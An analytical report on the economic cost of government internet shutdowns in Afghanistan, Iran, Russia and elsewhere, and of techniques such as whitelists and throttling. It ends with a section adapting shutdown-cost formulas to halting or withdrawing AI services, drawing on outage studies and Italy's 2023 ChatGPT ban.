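Afghanistan is perhaps the strongest case of cost shortening a shutdown. In mid-September 2025 the Taliban began cutting fibre-optic internet in several provinces, saying this would curb immorality. Mobile internet kept working. A national shutdown that also stopped phone calls began on 29 September and lasted 48 hours.

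The Taliban kept up a narrower internet cut for about two weeks but abandoned a total one in two days. The total cut stopped flights, disrupted banks and left government offices unable to reach each other. The BBC reported that the prime minister had ordered service restored, although the Taliban's supreme leader was widely believed to be behind the ban. This suggests that officials who had to run the country objected to it.

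The lost GDP probably did not persuade the Taliban. It was under $5 million by West's method without the multiplier. The Taliban themselves bore an unusually large share of the disruption because they needed phones to govern and command their forces.

Other factors could explain why the Taliban restored service. Aid agencies and the United Nations pressed for restoration, and a dispute within the leadership might have ended the cut even if the cut had caused little disruption. The Taliban denied that there had been a ban and blamed old cables. A technical fault is hard to reconcile with weeks of announced provincial cuts, but the denial left no public record of why service returned. About a week later, users reported new restrictions on social media content, so if the Taliban had learned anything about cost, it was to choose a narrower restriction.

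### Narrower exam cuts

Shutdowns during exams allow a fairer comparison than shutdowns during uprisings, because several governments face the same problem every year and none expects cheating to threaten its hold on power. The gain from an exam shutdown is small, so even a modest cost should affect the decision.

In 2018 Algeria cut the entire internet for about an hour at the start of each school-leaving exam. By 2025 it was blocking messaging apps instead. Jordan blocks only messaging apps, and Kenya blocks Telegram. Iraq still disconnects the whole country. It did so 36 times between May and September 2025, for about two hours a day, and there were 16 more cuts in the Kurdistan region alone. Syria continued its national cuts after the fall of the Assad government.

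Algeria's change can't be attributed to cost estimates without cabinet papers or a public explanation. It is consistent with concern about cost, because students mostly share answers through apps, and blocking the apps stops most of that sharing while letting banks and shops stay online. But officials may instead have acquired better blocking equipment, or responded to years of campaigning and public complaints.

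Iraq came close to providing a cleaner test of whether cost restrains governments. In May 2023 its communications ministry announced that it had refused the education ministry's request for internet shutdowns during exams. The communications ministry was responsible for telecoms, so it had a reason to care about the losses, while the education ministry would have been blamed for leaked exam papers. The shutdowns began about two weeks after the refusal.

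The number of exam shutdowns gives no clear sign overall that governments are showing restraint. The Internet Society counted 17 in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. The fall in 2025 could be the start of a decline or just the result of a different exam timetable.

### Courts

Courts have limited shutdowns more openly than cabinets have, but mainly on legal grounds. In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects online trade, and that the government must publish shutdown orders and keep them proportionate. This made business losses relevant to whether an order was lawful. But the court did not restore Kashmir's internet. Restrictions there lasted about another year, and for most of that time mobile connections were kept slow.

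In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended an order to cut the internet during exams in parts of West Bengal, finding it poorly reasoned and disproportionate. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African countries, ruled that shutdowns in Senegal had been unlawful. Rosson and Anthonio list this as the fourth shutdown case the court has heard since 2020. Such rulings add a legal risk that can affect a government's decision to order a shutdown, but they often come after the internet is back.

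Promises to keep the internet on are less reliable. The Democratic Republic of Congo made one for its 2023 elections, but in January 2025, when it was losing a war and rebels were advancing on Goma, it cut access in the city.

### Where high costs did not prevent a shutdown

Iran's shutdowns in 2026 are the strongest evidence against the idea that cost alone restrains governments. The day after January's national shutdown ended, the communications minister put the loss at $32 million to $38 million a day. About five weeks later, the government cut the internet again for 86 days. This was the longest disruption ever documented in Iran, according to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka. At the minister's rate, the second shutdown would have cost around $3 billion.

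*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) cites measurements that put national connectivity at about 1% to 4% of its usual level after 28 February, so the second cut was no milder than the first. The government must have known about the loss, because one of its own ministers had published it.

The war explains much of Iran's decision, because a government under bombardment may fear spies, cyberattacks and another uprising, and each of these makes a shutdown seem more valuable. Cost may still have influenced how long the shutdown lasted and who suffered from it. The government gave some businesses access before the general public, which reduced the pressure to reconnect everyone. So a large, known loss did not prevent the shutdown, but we can't conclude that the loss had no effect.

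Russia is a richer country with a large digital economy, and it has ordered internet cuts on a huge scale. Officials say the mobile cuts defend against Ukrainian drones, although many took place in regions without drone attacks. The cuts continued despite losses that Top10VPN put at $11.9 billion in 2025. Even a third of that would exceed most countries' estimated losses.

The hours Togo chose also suggest that its government cared more about stopping people from organising and protesting than about protecting business. From 1 July to 5 September 2025, the authorities slowed the internet so much that it was practically useless from 9 a.m. to midnight every day. Those roughly 1,000 hours included nearly all of the working day, which a government trying to protect business would have left alone.

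The cases suggest that cost influences the form and length of a shutdown more than it influences whether a threatened government orders one. Cost probably matters most when the government gains little, as with exam shutdowns, or when the shutdown stops the government's own work, as in Afghanistan. This judgement is based on a handful of cases, most of which have other plausible explanations.

### Do officials use cost estimates?

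It is hard to check whether officials take cost estimates into account, because a government that doesn't acknowledge a shutdown won't explain how it weighed the cost. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest shutdowns in 2025.

India provides the best evidence of neglect. In December 2021 a parliamentary committee on communications and information technology reported that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states had ordered. The government had not studied the shutdowns' economic impact or whether they worked. By then India had for several years ordered more shutdowns than any other country.

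The committee had to use outside figures. It cited the telecoms industry's estimate that operators lose 24.5 million rupees an hour in each service area affected by a shutdown, and a newspaper report that shutdowns had cost India $2.8 billion in 2020. The second figure matches Top10VPN's estimate for that year, so it almost certainly came from COST. The committee recommended that the government keep a central record of shutdowns and commission a study of their impact and effectiveness.

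A campaigners' estimate did reach legislators and helped them argue that officials should measure the loss. Such figures are useful for that, but this falls well short of stopping a shutdown. India's total later fell without any sign that officials had begun to weigh the cost. Iran's government had an official estimate and went on to order its longest shutdown.

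## How governments make shutdowns cheaper for themselves

A government can reduce the cost of a shutdown without calling it off by keeping the parts of the internet that carry payments, deliveries and its own work, and cutting the rest. Iran and Russia have both done this, and officials in both countries gave economic reasons. In September 2025 Russia's digital ministry published a list of apps that would keep working during its mobile internet shutdowns, and said this would "reduce the inconvenience caused to citizens", according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). In April 2026 an Iranian spokesperson said the country's top security body had approved special access for firms "to preserve businesses during times of crisis", according to Arab News' *Iran eases Internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month*.

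These statements are more direct evidence that officials care about cost than the yearly counts of shutdowns are. Both governments kept cutting the internet, but cost seems to have changed how they did it. Protecting the economy probably wasn't the only motive, though. Russia added the channel of Vladimir Solovyov, a pro-Kremlin broadcaster, to its list in April 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026), even though keeping that channel online protects almost no economic output.

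### What each technique keeps running

| Technique | What keeps running | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic network | Banks, ministries and apps with servers inside the country | Anyone who needs a foreign site, customer or supplier |
| Whitelist (a list of approved sites and services) | Everything on the list | Customers of unlisted firms |
| Tiered access (wider internet for approved people or firms) | Licensed companies, some professions, officials | The general public and informal traders |
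| Mobile-only cut | Fixed lines in homes and offices | Couriers, taxi drivers, shops with mobile card terminals, poorer households |
| Local cut | The rest of the country | Everyone in the area |
| Throttling of foreign sites | Domestic sites, at normal speed | Users of foreign platforms, and local firms that host their sites abroad |

A whitelist needs equipment that inspects each connection and lets it through only if its destination is on the list. Tiered access exempts particular people or SIM cards from the shutdown, rather than particular websites.

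Local cuts need the least new technology. In January 2026, Abolhassan Firouzabadi, a former head of Iran's cyberspace centre, recommended that officials restrict access only at certain hours or in certain regions, and leave text messages and domestic platforms working (bne IntelliNews, *Iran's former cyber chief says internet shutdown tool will soon be beyond*, 2026).

### Iran's domestic network and paid exemptions

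When Iran's international gateway discards foreign traffic, a bank in Tehran can still reach its branches over the domestic network, the National Information Network. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka call this network the foundation for prolonged shutdowns.

In the first shutdown of 2026, in January, the authorities also disrupted the domestic network for about ten days. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) describes this as a rushed reaction to the protests. In the second shutdown, they kept the domestic network running and later made Google Search available through it. The first shutdown lasted 17 days and the second 86. Keeping the domestic network running may have made the second shutdown easier to sustain by lowering its cost, but that shutdown took place during a war, which could explain its length just as well.

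Iran also gave some people access that the public had lost. "White" SIM cards, which bypass the national filters, have existed in some form since at least 2013. Alimardani (2026) argues in *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* that the government now uses them for propaganda. On 10 March the government's spokesperson promised opportunities to those "who can carry our voice further", and five days later the foreign minister gave an American television interview over Zoom.

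The scheme for businesses, Internet Pro, works more like a licence. Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The applicant shows a business licence, commercial card or similar proof of eligibility.
2. The telecoms operator checks that the applicant's national ID matches the owner of the SIM card. Some merchants also have to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce.
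3. The applicant accepts responsibility for how the connection is used.
4. The operator opens access from a specific, often fixed, internet address, so the authorities can trace everything the user does.

Doctors and university professors could also get it, according to IranWire. Three users told Filterwatch in early April that it let them use WhatsApp, because of "business needs", but not Telegram.

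The government has been inconsistent about the policy. Filterwatch reports that the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, set out the plan in a newspaper on 14 April. ABC17 News later quoted Hashemi as saying that tiered internet "has no validity", and an adviser as saying the ministry had nothing to do with Internet Pro. After the government restored access in May, a cybersecurity expert told DW that the scheme appeared to be continuing. At that point 86% of Iran's connectivity had returned but only about 40% of its traffic, according to OPB. In October, according to Radio Farda, a government spokesperson said officials were still slowing the internet on purpose.

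### The market in ways around the cut

People without an exemption had to pay for access to the open internet. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users. Before the war, a VPN usually cost less than $2 a month. During the war, prices rose to between 2 and 2.5 times that level, and many VPNs were no longer enough to reach the open internet. Sellers began to offer "configurations", custom connection profiles that did reach it, for 4 million to 7 million rials a gigabyte, compared with about 100,000 rials a gigabyte for getting round the filters previously. Payande puts the increase at up to 40 to 50 times, although the upper price is 70 times the old one.

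At market exchange rates, a configuration cost roughly $2 to $5 a gigabyte. Internet Pro's first package cost about $11 for 50 gigabytes, according to DW, or about 22 cents a gigabyte. The large price gap made resale predictable, and Stephen N R reports in *Digital bomb* that Internet Pro SIM cards soon appeared on the black market.

Nobody seems to know how large the whole market for circumvention tools is. In January, Firouzabadi put yearly spending at 4 trillion to 5 trillion tomans. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian vice president gave a figure of 12 trillion in August, and that a user on X claimed 105 trillion in September without citing a source.

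Most of this money passes from users to sellers, so an estimate that counted it all as lost output would be too high. Who receives the money matters more to whether the losses restrain the government. Many Iranians on X accuse the Revolutionary Guards and the bodies that filter the internet of profiting from VPN sales, but their posts offer no proof. If they are right, some supporters of a shutdown make money from it, and a higher national loss would do little to change their minds.

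### Russia's approved list

Russia began cutting mobile internet in May 2025, officially to defend against Ukrainian drones, and the cuts were indiscriminate at first. By December there were about 2,000 a month, according to Kolomychenko's *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (2025). People ordered taxis by landline and paid in cash.

The first whitelist, in September 2025, covered government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and MAX, a state-backed messaging app, but not WhatsApp. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, promised that the list would include "all resources needed for life", according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025). Kommersant reports that the list had more than 900 services by November 2026, and that Shadaev said it had almost reached operators' technical limit.

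Russia has over 6 million companies and sole traders, so there is about one listed service for every 6,700 of them. The list also protects the sales that many small firms make through listed marketplaces. But a firm that relies on its own website has no official way to apply for a place on the list, according to Kolomychenko, and excluded firms complain of unfair competition. The state also uses the list to pressure companies. In February 2026 the security service told banks to install surveillance equipment and removed from the list those that hadn't, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin to use taxes to take control of RuNet*.

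Russia's restrictions on mobile internet began as an exception and became routine. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, cites data on about a billion mobile sessions. In July 2026, only 30.5% of sessions in central Russia were unrestricted, compared with about 49% in Moscow and about 12% in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod. Officials may be restricting Moscow less because so much business happens there, but the gap could also exist because the border regions are closer to the war.

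### Sixteen kilobytes of a page

Russia restricts fixed connections more selectively, by throttling foreign sites. A 16-kilobyte cap on each connection to sites that use Cloudflare began on 9 June 2025. Cloudflare's Tremante and Starzak explain in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* that Russian providers block each connection after 10 to 14 packets of data. The page stalls half-loaded, which looks to the user like a bad connection. Cloudflare can't fix this because the interference happens inside Russian providers' networks.

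Russian sites with Russian hosts keep working, which gives people a reason to switch to them. Russian firms that use Cloudflare or the European hosts Hetzner and OVH lose customers in Russia. They can change providers, but Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain* (2025) warns that the restriction leaves Russian businesses exposed to attacks that flood sites with traffic, which Cloudflare protects against.

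Throttling also lowers the political risk. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* suggests that the authorities slowed YouTube instead of banning it because they feared a public backlash. By February 2025 YouTube's traffic in Russia had fallen by 80%, but its monthly users had fallen only from 96 million to somewhat below 90 million. Many people may have watched less, and others may have used VPNs, which make their traffic appear to come from abroad.

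### Payments, deliveries and exports

These exemptions work best for domestic payments. Iran's card transactions in the winter of 2025–26 were only about 6% below expected, despite 41 days of disruption. Russia had more trouble, because many of its card terminals rely on the mobile networks it was cutting. Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025) reported that the 2025 plan was meant to keep links between machines open so that cash machines would work. But in March 2026, when the authorities first used whitelists on a large scale in Moscow, card terminals in the city centre failed and couriers stopped working.

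The newspaper Kommersant estimated that Moscow businesses lost 3 billion to 5 billion roubles (roughly $40 million to $67 million) over five days, according to *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026). Zair-Bek, a human rights activist, doesn't say how Kommersant calculated this.

Sites on the list were not always accessible. In late July the website of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, would not load on any of the four big mobile networks, according to Aris. One likely reason for such failures is that a listed site may load its payment form, security certificate or map from an unlisted company, which the filter will block. Antipov (2026), in *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит*, reports that the whitelist also didn't help during a disruption in Moscow and St Petersburg on 23 November. But this may have been an ordinary fault, since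 Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gives the cause as unknown.

Exporters in Iran did badly because a domestic network cannot connect them to buyers abroad. During the January cut, traders could not send emails or receive shipping documents, and trucks were stuck at the border, according to Financial Tribune's *Iran’s Foreign Trade Comes Under Pressure as Internet Disruptions Bite*. It cites industry estimates that 50% to 60% of trading firms had suspended work or were doing the minimum. Customs officials said their own main systems were still running. Both accounts can be true, because those systems cannot process a shipment if the exporter's paperwork never arrives.

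Arab Times' *Internet Shutdown Disrupts Iran's Saffron Exports as Digital Blackout Enters 60th Day* (2026) reported that saffron exporters were still struggling to contact buyers and arrange shipments on 28 April, a problem that Internet Pro should have solved. The scheme was only weeks old, so some exporters may not have had access yet. IODA's data also showed only a slight rise in the kinds of traffic that Internet Pro users would generate.

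Some of the damage doesn't show up in sales. According to Iran Daily, Tehran's e-commerce association warned that the shutdown had disrupted updates to security equipment, which leaves firms easier to hack after the internet returns. In Russia, mobile data use fell 22% in the first half of 2026, but operators' revenue held up because customers pay for data and calls in one package.

### The price of the equipment

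The filters themselves are fairly cheap. In 2024 Russia planned to spend nearly 60 billion roubles ($660 million) on its filtering system between 2025 and 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia to spend over half a billion dollars to bolster internet censorship* (2024). It now wants to raise the system's capacity 2.5 times by 2030. The cost is 83.7 billion roubles according to bne IntelliNews, or 15 billion according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*, though the lower figure may cover only part of the programme. Even the higher figure, about $1.1 billion, is less than a tenth of Top10VPN's estimate of what Russia's shutdowns cost in 2025 alone.

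Capacity matters because some of the filters get overloaded and then let traffic through unchecked, according to Free Russia Forum's *Russia’s Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity* (2026).

Companies bear the larger expense, because they have to move their data to domestic hosts, replace foreign software and keep their entries on the list up to date. No published estimate of a shutdown's cost seems to include this spending, which companies incur even when the internet is on.

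### When a cheaper day makes a costlier shutdown

A whitelist can lower the cost of each day and still raise the total. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Full cut | Cut with a whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost per day | $100 million | $40 million |
| Length | 5 days | 20 days |
| Total loss | $500 million | $800 million |

The whitelist cuts the daily loss by 60%, but the shutdown lasts 20 days instead of five, so the total loss rises by 60%. The total would have stayed the same if the shutdown had lasted 12.5 days, or 2.5 times its original length. People who depend on unlisted services are much worse off than the rise in the total suggests, because they go without those services for four times as long.

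How much longer a whitelist makes a shutdown last depends on why the government wants the shutdown. In the earlier example of a president facing protests, each day of the shutdown was worth half as much as the day before, and the president bore 5% of the national loss. A whitelist would cut the president's loss from $5 million a day to $2 million. The sixth day is worth about $3.1 million to the president and the seventh about $1.6 million, so the shutdown would last six days instead of five. The total national loss would fall from $500 million to $240 million.

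Shutdowns to defend against drones are different, because a day of shutdown is worth as much tomorrow as it is today. Suppose each day is worth $3 million to the president. If each day personally cost the president $5 million, the president would never order the shutdown. If it cost $2 million, the president would order it and keep it going for as long as the drones kept coming. The country would then lose $40 million a day, perhaps for years, from a shutdown that would otherwise not have happened.

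Russia's restrictions look more like this second case, though the evidence doesn't prove it. They spread after the whitelist was introduced, and in October 2026 mobile internet in central Moscow was mostly limited to the whitelist for three days while Vladimir Putin attended two summits, according to BFM.ru. But drone attacks continued throughout, and Moscow had also lost mobile internet before the Victory Day parade in May 2025, when there was no whitelist.

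Iran's own figures also show that a longer shutdown can cost businesses more in total even when they lose less each day. If the ministry's wartime rate of $2.2 million a day had applied for all 86 days of the second shutdown, businesses would have lost about $189 million. That is 70% more than the $111 million the ministry counted in January, even though the daily loss was 80% lower. The two figures may not cover the same firms.

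### Satellites and the electricity remark

Partial cuts only work if people can't easily get round them. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypasses Iran's gateway. According to Digital Impact Lab, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said on 30 September 2026 that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet.

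A national power cut would cost far more than an internet shutdown. Iran produces about $1 billion of output a day. If a power cut stopped half of that, the loss would be $500 million a day, more than 12 times the usual estimate of $40 million for an internet shutdown. The power cut would also shut down banks, water pumps and the government's own offices, while Starlink terminals with batteries or generators could stay online. Digital Impact Lab reads the remark as an attempt to put people off buying terminals, and found no other official repeating it. That reading seems right, since a power cut would undo the government's years of work to make shutdowns cheaper.

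Starlink terminals are also still too rare in Iran to defeat a shutdown. Activists estimate that there are about 50,000, according to Arab News' *Iran declares Starlink ‘legitimate target’ as internet blackout enters second month*. Even if ten people shared each one, the terminals would serve less than 1% of the population. But a few are enough to get footage of a crackdown out of the country, as protesters did in January. Iran says it disabled Starlink during those protests, according to AFP's *Accès internet* (2026), but the footage suggests it did not fully succeed.

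Firouzabadi instead argued that Iran should find other ways to manage a crisis. He expected governments to lose the ability to cut the internet within two or three years, as ordinary devices begin to connect directly to satellites. So satellites could lead a government to give up on shutdowns or to impose a more destructive one, probably depending on how threatened it feels.

In Russia the pressure comes mainly from VPNs. Starlink doesn't officially operate there, and Zair-Bek reports that terminals get a signal only in narrow strips along the border. The newest VPNs disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted data, such as a bank transfer, which makes it hard to filter. Blocking each VPN as it appears therefore can't keep up, and Zair-Bek believes this is why the state is testing whitelists, which block everything it hasn't approved. A permanent national whitelist would block most VPNs,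 but it would also cut off every company that isn't on the list.

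## Estimating the cost of shutting down AI

Estimating the cost of an AI shutdown, like that of an internet shutdown, requires knowing what stops, for how long, and what people do instead. Estimates for AI need to be more careful about what stops, because a government or company can halt the training of new models, withdraw one model from service, or stop AI services generally.

| | First hour | First week | First year |
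|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Developers lose computing time | Developers also fall behind schedule | Users miss out on better models, and builders, chip makers and investors lose money |
| Withdrawing one model | Users lose work in progress, and products that run on the model fail | Most users switch to another model, and firms pay to test it | The developer loses revenue, and firms that customised the model lose much of that work |
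| Stopping AI services generally | Most people postpone work, but processes that AI runs on its own stop | Firms miss deadlines and look for staff to do what AI was doing | Firms hire and retrain, and the economy loses what AI was adding to productivity |

### Halting training

A developer that stops training can keep serving customers with its existing models, as OpenAI did in September 2026, so at first it bears almost the whole loss itself. If it rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each (both figures are illustrative), leaving them idle costs it about $50 million a week. The loss is smaller if it can use the chips to serve customers.

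A long halt would also hit the data-centre construction boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. A reversal would have roughly the opposite effect, a loss of $90 billion to $180 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. A halt to training alone might cost less, because data centres also run models for customers. Most of the equipment is imported, so foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss, and US GDP doesn't include that part.

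The largest cost may come later, from the delay to better models. Suppose better models would add 0.5% to GDP each year. After a one-year halt, GDP would be about $150 billion a year lower than it would otherwise have been, until developers made up the lost time. Nobody knows whether 0.5% is the right figure, or how much of the delay developers could make up.

### Adapting the internet formula

For AI, West's formula for a national internet shutdown needs a further term for work that people can do another way:

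loss = GDP × days/365 × share of output that depends on AI × share that cannot be substituted + knock-on loss

Output depends on AI if someone uses AI at any step in producing it. The share that cannot be substituted is the part of this output that people don't produce another way, such as with a rival model or their own effort, and don't make up later. The knock-on loss is the output lost at firms that don't use AI themselves but are waiting for a firm that does.

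This example estimates the cost of a one-week halt to all generative AI services in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States. An order that also covered banks' fraud filters and search engines, which use other kinds of AI, would cost more. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of American users that AI supported about 20% of their work on average. About 56% of working-age adults use it, so it supports roughly 11% of all work. From this, the example assumes that 10% of output depends on AI. The other inputs are guesses that 20% of this output has no substitute and that the knock-on loss is a quarter of the direct loss.

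Direct loss: $30,000 billion × 7/365 × 10% × 20% = $11.5 billion

With knock-on loss: $11.5 billion × 1.25 = $14.4 billion

The total is 2.5% of the week's GDP. The next table shows how the direct loss changes with the two main inputs.

| Share of output that depends on AI | 2% has no substitute | 20% has no substitute | 80% has no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.6bn | $5.8bn | $23.0bn |
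| 10% | $1.2bn | $11.5bn | $46.0bn |
| 20% | $2.3bn | $23.0bn | $92.1bn |

The estimate changes fourfold from top to bottom but 40-fold from left to right. Surveys narrow down the first input, but almost any value of the second could be reasonable for some kind of shutdown. A figure of 2% might suit the withdrawal of one model when its rivals can do the same job. If that model supported a third of AI-dependent output, withdrawing it for a week would cost about $380 million, a thirtieth of the direct cost of stopping every service. 80% might suit a company that has automated its customer service and dismissed the staff.

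The share also changes during a shutdown. In the first hour, most people can do something else and catch up later, so the share might be 5%, for a loss of $17 million. Over a year, firms would hire people and rebuild older processes. Even if that brought the average down to 10%, the loss would be $300 billion.

The time AI saves workers provides a rough check on this estimate. In late 2024, workers who used AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) calculated that this would make the whole workforce 1.1% more productive. If everyone went back to working without AI, a week's halt would therefore cost about $6.3 billion, roughly half the direct loss in the example. The survey data are two years old, so anyone repeating the calculation should use the latest value in the quarterly series by Bick,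 Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The researchers produce that series by asking people how many more hours they would have needed without AI, which is close to what an estimator wants to know.

No published study seems to measure three of the inputs: the share without a substitute when every AI service stops, the output of processes that AI runs without staff, and the knock-on loss. Companies could learn a lot about the first by switching off their AI tools for a day and recording what they fail to deliver.

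### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns, which is the closest thing to a test of a government order. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared four working days before the ban with four after it, and subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy.

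They found no significant effect on overall output. On a typical day about 23% of users produced something, and the margin of error rules out that proportion falling by more than about 4%. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they stopped losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. The main sign of harm was that Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a bug or finishing a requested change.

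The main measure records whether someone produced anything that day, so a programmer who wrote half as much code would look the same as before. (Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions.) More importantly, Italy withdrew one chatbot while leaving GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, available. Interest in VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor also jumped, so some people probably kept using ChatGPT. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of withdrawing one chatbot, but provides little evidence about those of a general halt.

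They also reflect how programmers used AI in 2023, when they asked ChatGPT a question and pasted in the answer. Current models carry out whole tasks. Some articles still cite the first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which used a different main measure of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version.

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to firms with less. A month of lost output can't explain that. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for a month would reduce its value by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a lasting ban, or something else may have lowered the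 same firms' value. Either way, the 9% shouldn't be included in an estimate of lost output.

### What outages show

Researchers have more outages to study than bans. Most outages affect every country at once, so researchers compare periods with and without an outage rather than places on either side of a boundary, as in Rajasthan.

Several studies look at share trading, where data are available by the minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) concludes that many investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect markets. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), reports that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Small investors' trades also stopped following the signals AI would have given them, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field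 for retail investors* (2025).

These studies show that people relied on ChatGPT, but a fall in trading doesn't mean an equal fall in output, since one trader's gain is often another's loss. An outage might even do some good. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether ChatGPT leads small investors to make the same trades, and concluded that such herding adds a new risk to the market.

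The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers since January 2025. Wu matched the outages with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which show when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after and 123% on the last day Wu measured. Over the four days the shortfall was 15%, or about 15 hours' worth of normal releases. Programmers caught up on some of the work, but apparently not all of it.

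The 15% figure has a margin of error from almost zero to 31%, and some releases may have come after the fourth day. The rebound could be chance, because its margin of error includes the level of a normal day. On a second blockchain, Base, Wu found no change in releases when combining all providers' outages, although some narrower comparisons showed a fall.

Programs that were already running kept trading as usual. They decide in milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to answer, so people use AI to write these programs, not to run them. Any estimate of the cost of an outage therefore has to consider how firms use AI. An outage delays the next product if a firm uses AI to build things, but it immediately stops any refunds or deliveries that AI runs.

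Outages of single services are routine. At least one of 17 AI developers had a disruption affecting programmers in about 14% of the hours Wu studied. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that days of heavy disruption across four AI services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, 39 of them at Claude. But Ookla, which did the analysis, counted days when complaints exceeded ten times a service's median for the whole period. A service that gained many users would therefore exceed that threshold more often even if it became no less reliable.

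Switching to a rival AI service is of little help when the services fail together. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September 2026, and that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. Monitor's Slovenian report, *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini*, adds Gemini to the list and says the disruption lasted nearly three hours at Claude and just over two at ChatGPT. It also says that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. We would expect that if most people can put off work for an afternoon, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with a week-long outage.

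### Four days without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The participants postponed tasks, accepted lower-quality work or worked overtime. Some asked colleagues for help, and a few found this more useful than AI.

Ten volunteers are too few to estimate the average loss, and the study's design probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. The volunteers knew the study would soon end, so it made sense to put work off. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

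Other workers seem to keep what they learn from AI. Wu cites a study of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. This may be because the agents had learned better ways to answer customers, while the student had handed over the whole task.

### Why usage overstates the loss

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Using 90% in the formula would overstate the share of Anthropic's output that would disappear without Claude, because its engineers still choose what to build, review the results, and could write some of the code themselves. Anthropic is also hardly typical, since it sells Claude to programmers. In February 2026 METR (2026),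 a group that evaluates AI, put Claude Code's share of all code contributions on GitHub at about 4%.

Elsewhere in the economy, AI use is widespread but uneven. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations, and for 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers used AI, though usually fewer than half did. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

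The best evidence on the gap between usage and output comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which matched more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, code contributions rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

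If AI disappeared and these programmers went back to their earlier output, contributions would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. Using contributions to measure the loss would overstate it almost threefold. The 23% may be out of date because it leaves out any effect of autonomous agents on releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate this effect because these agents can't release software directly.

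Releases rose less than code because people still have to review, test and publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. A simplified version of such a model, with equal weights, is:

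output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human review⁻³)^(−1/3)

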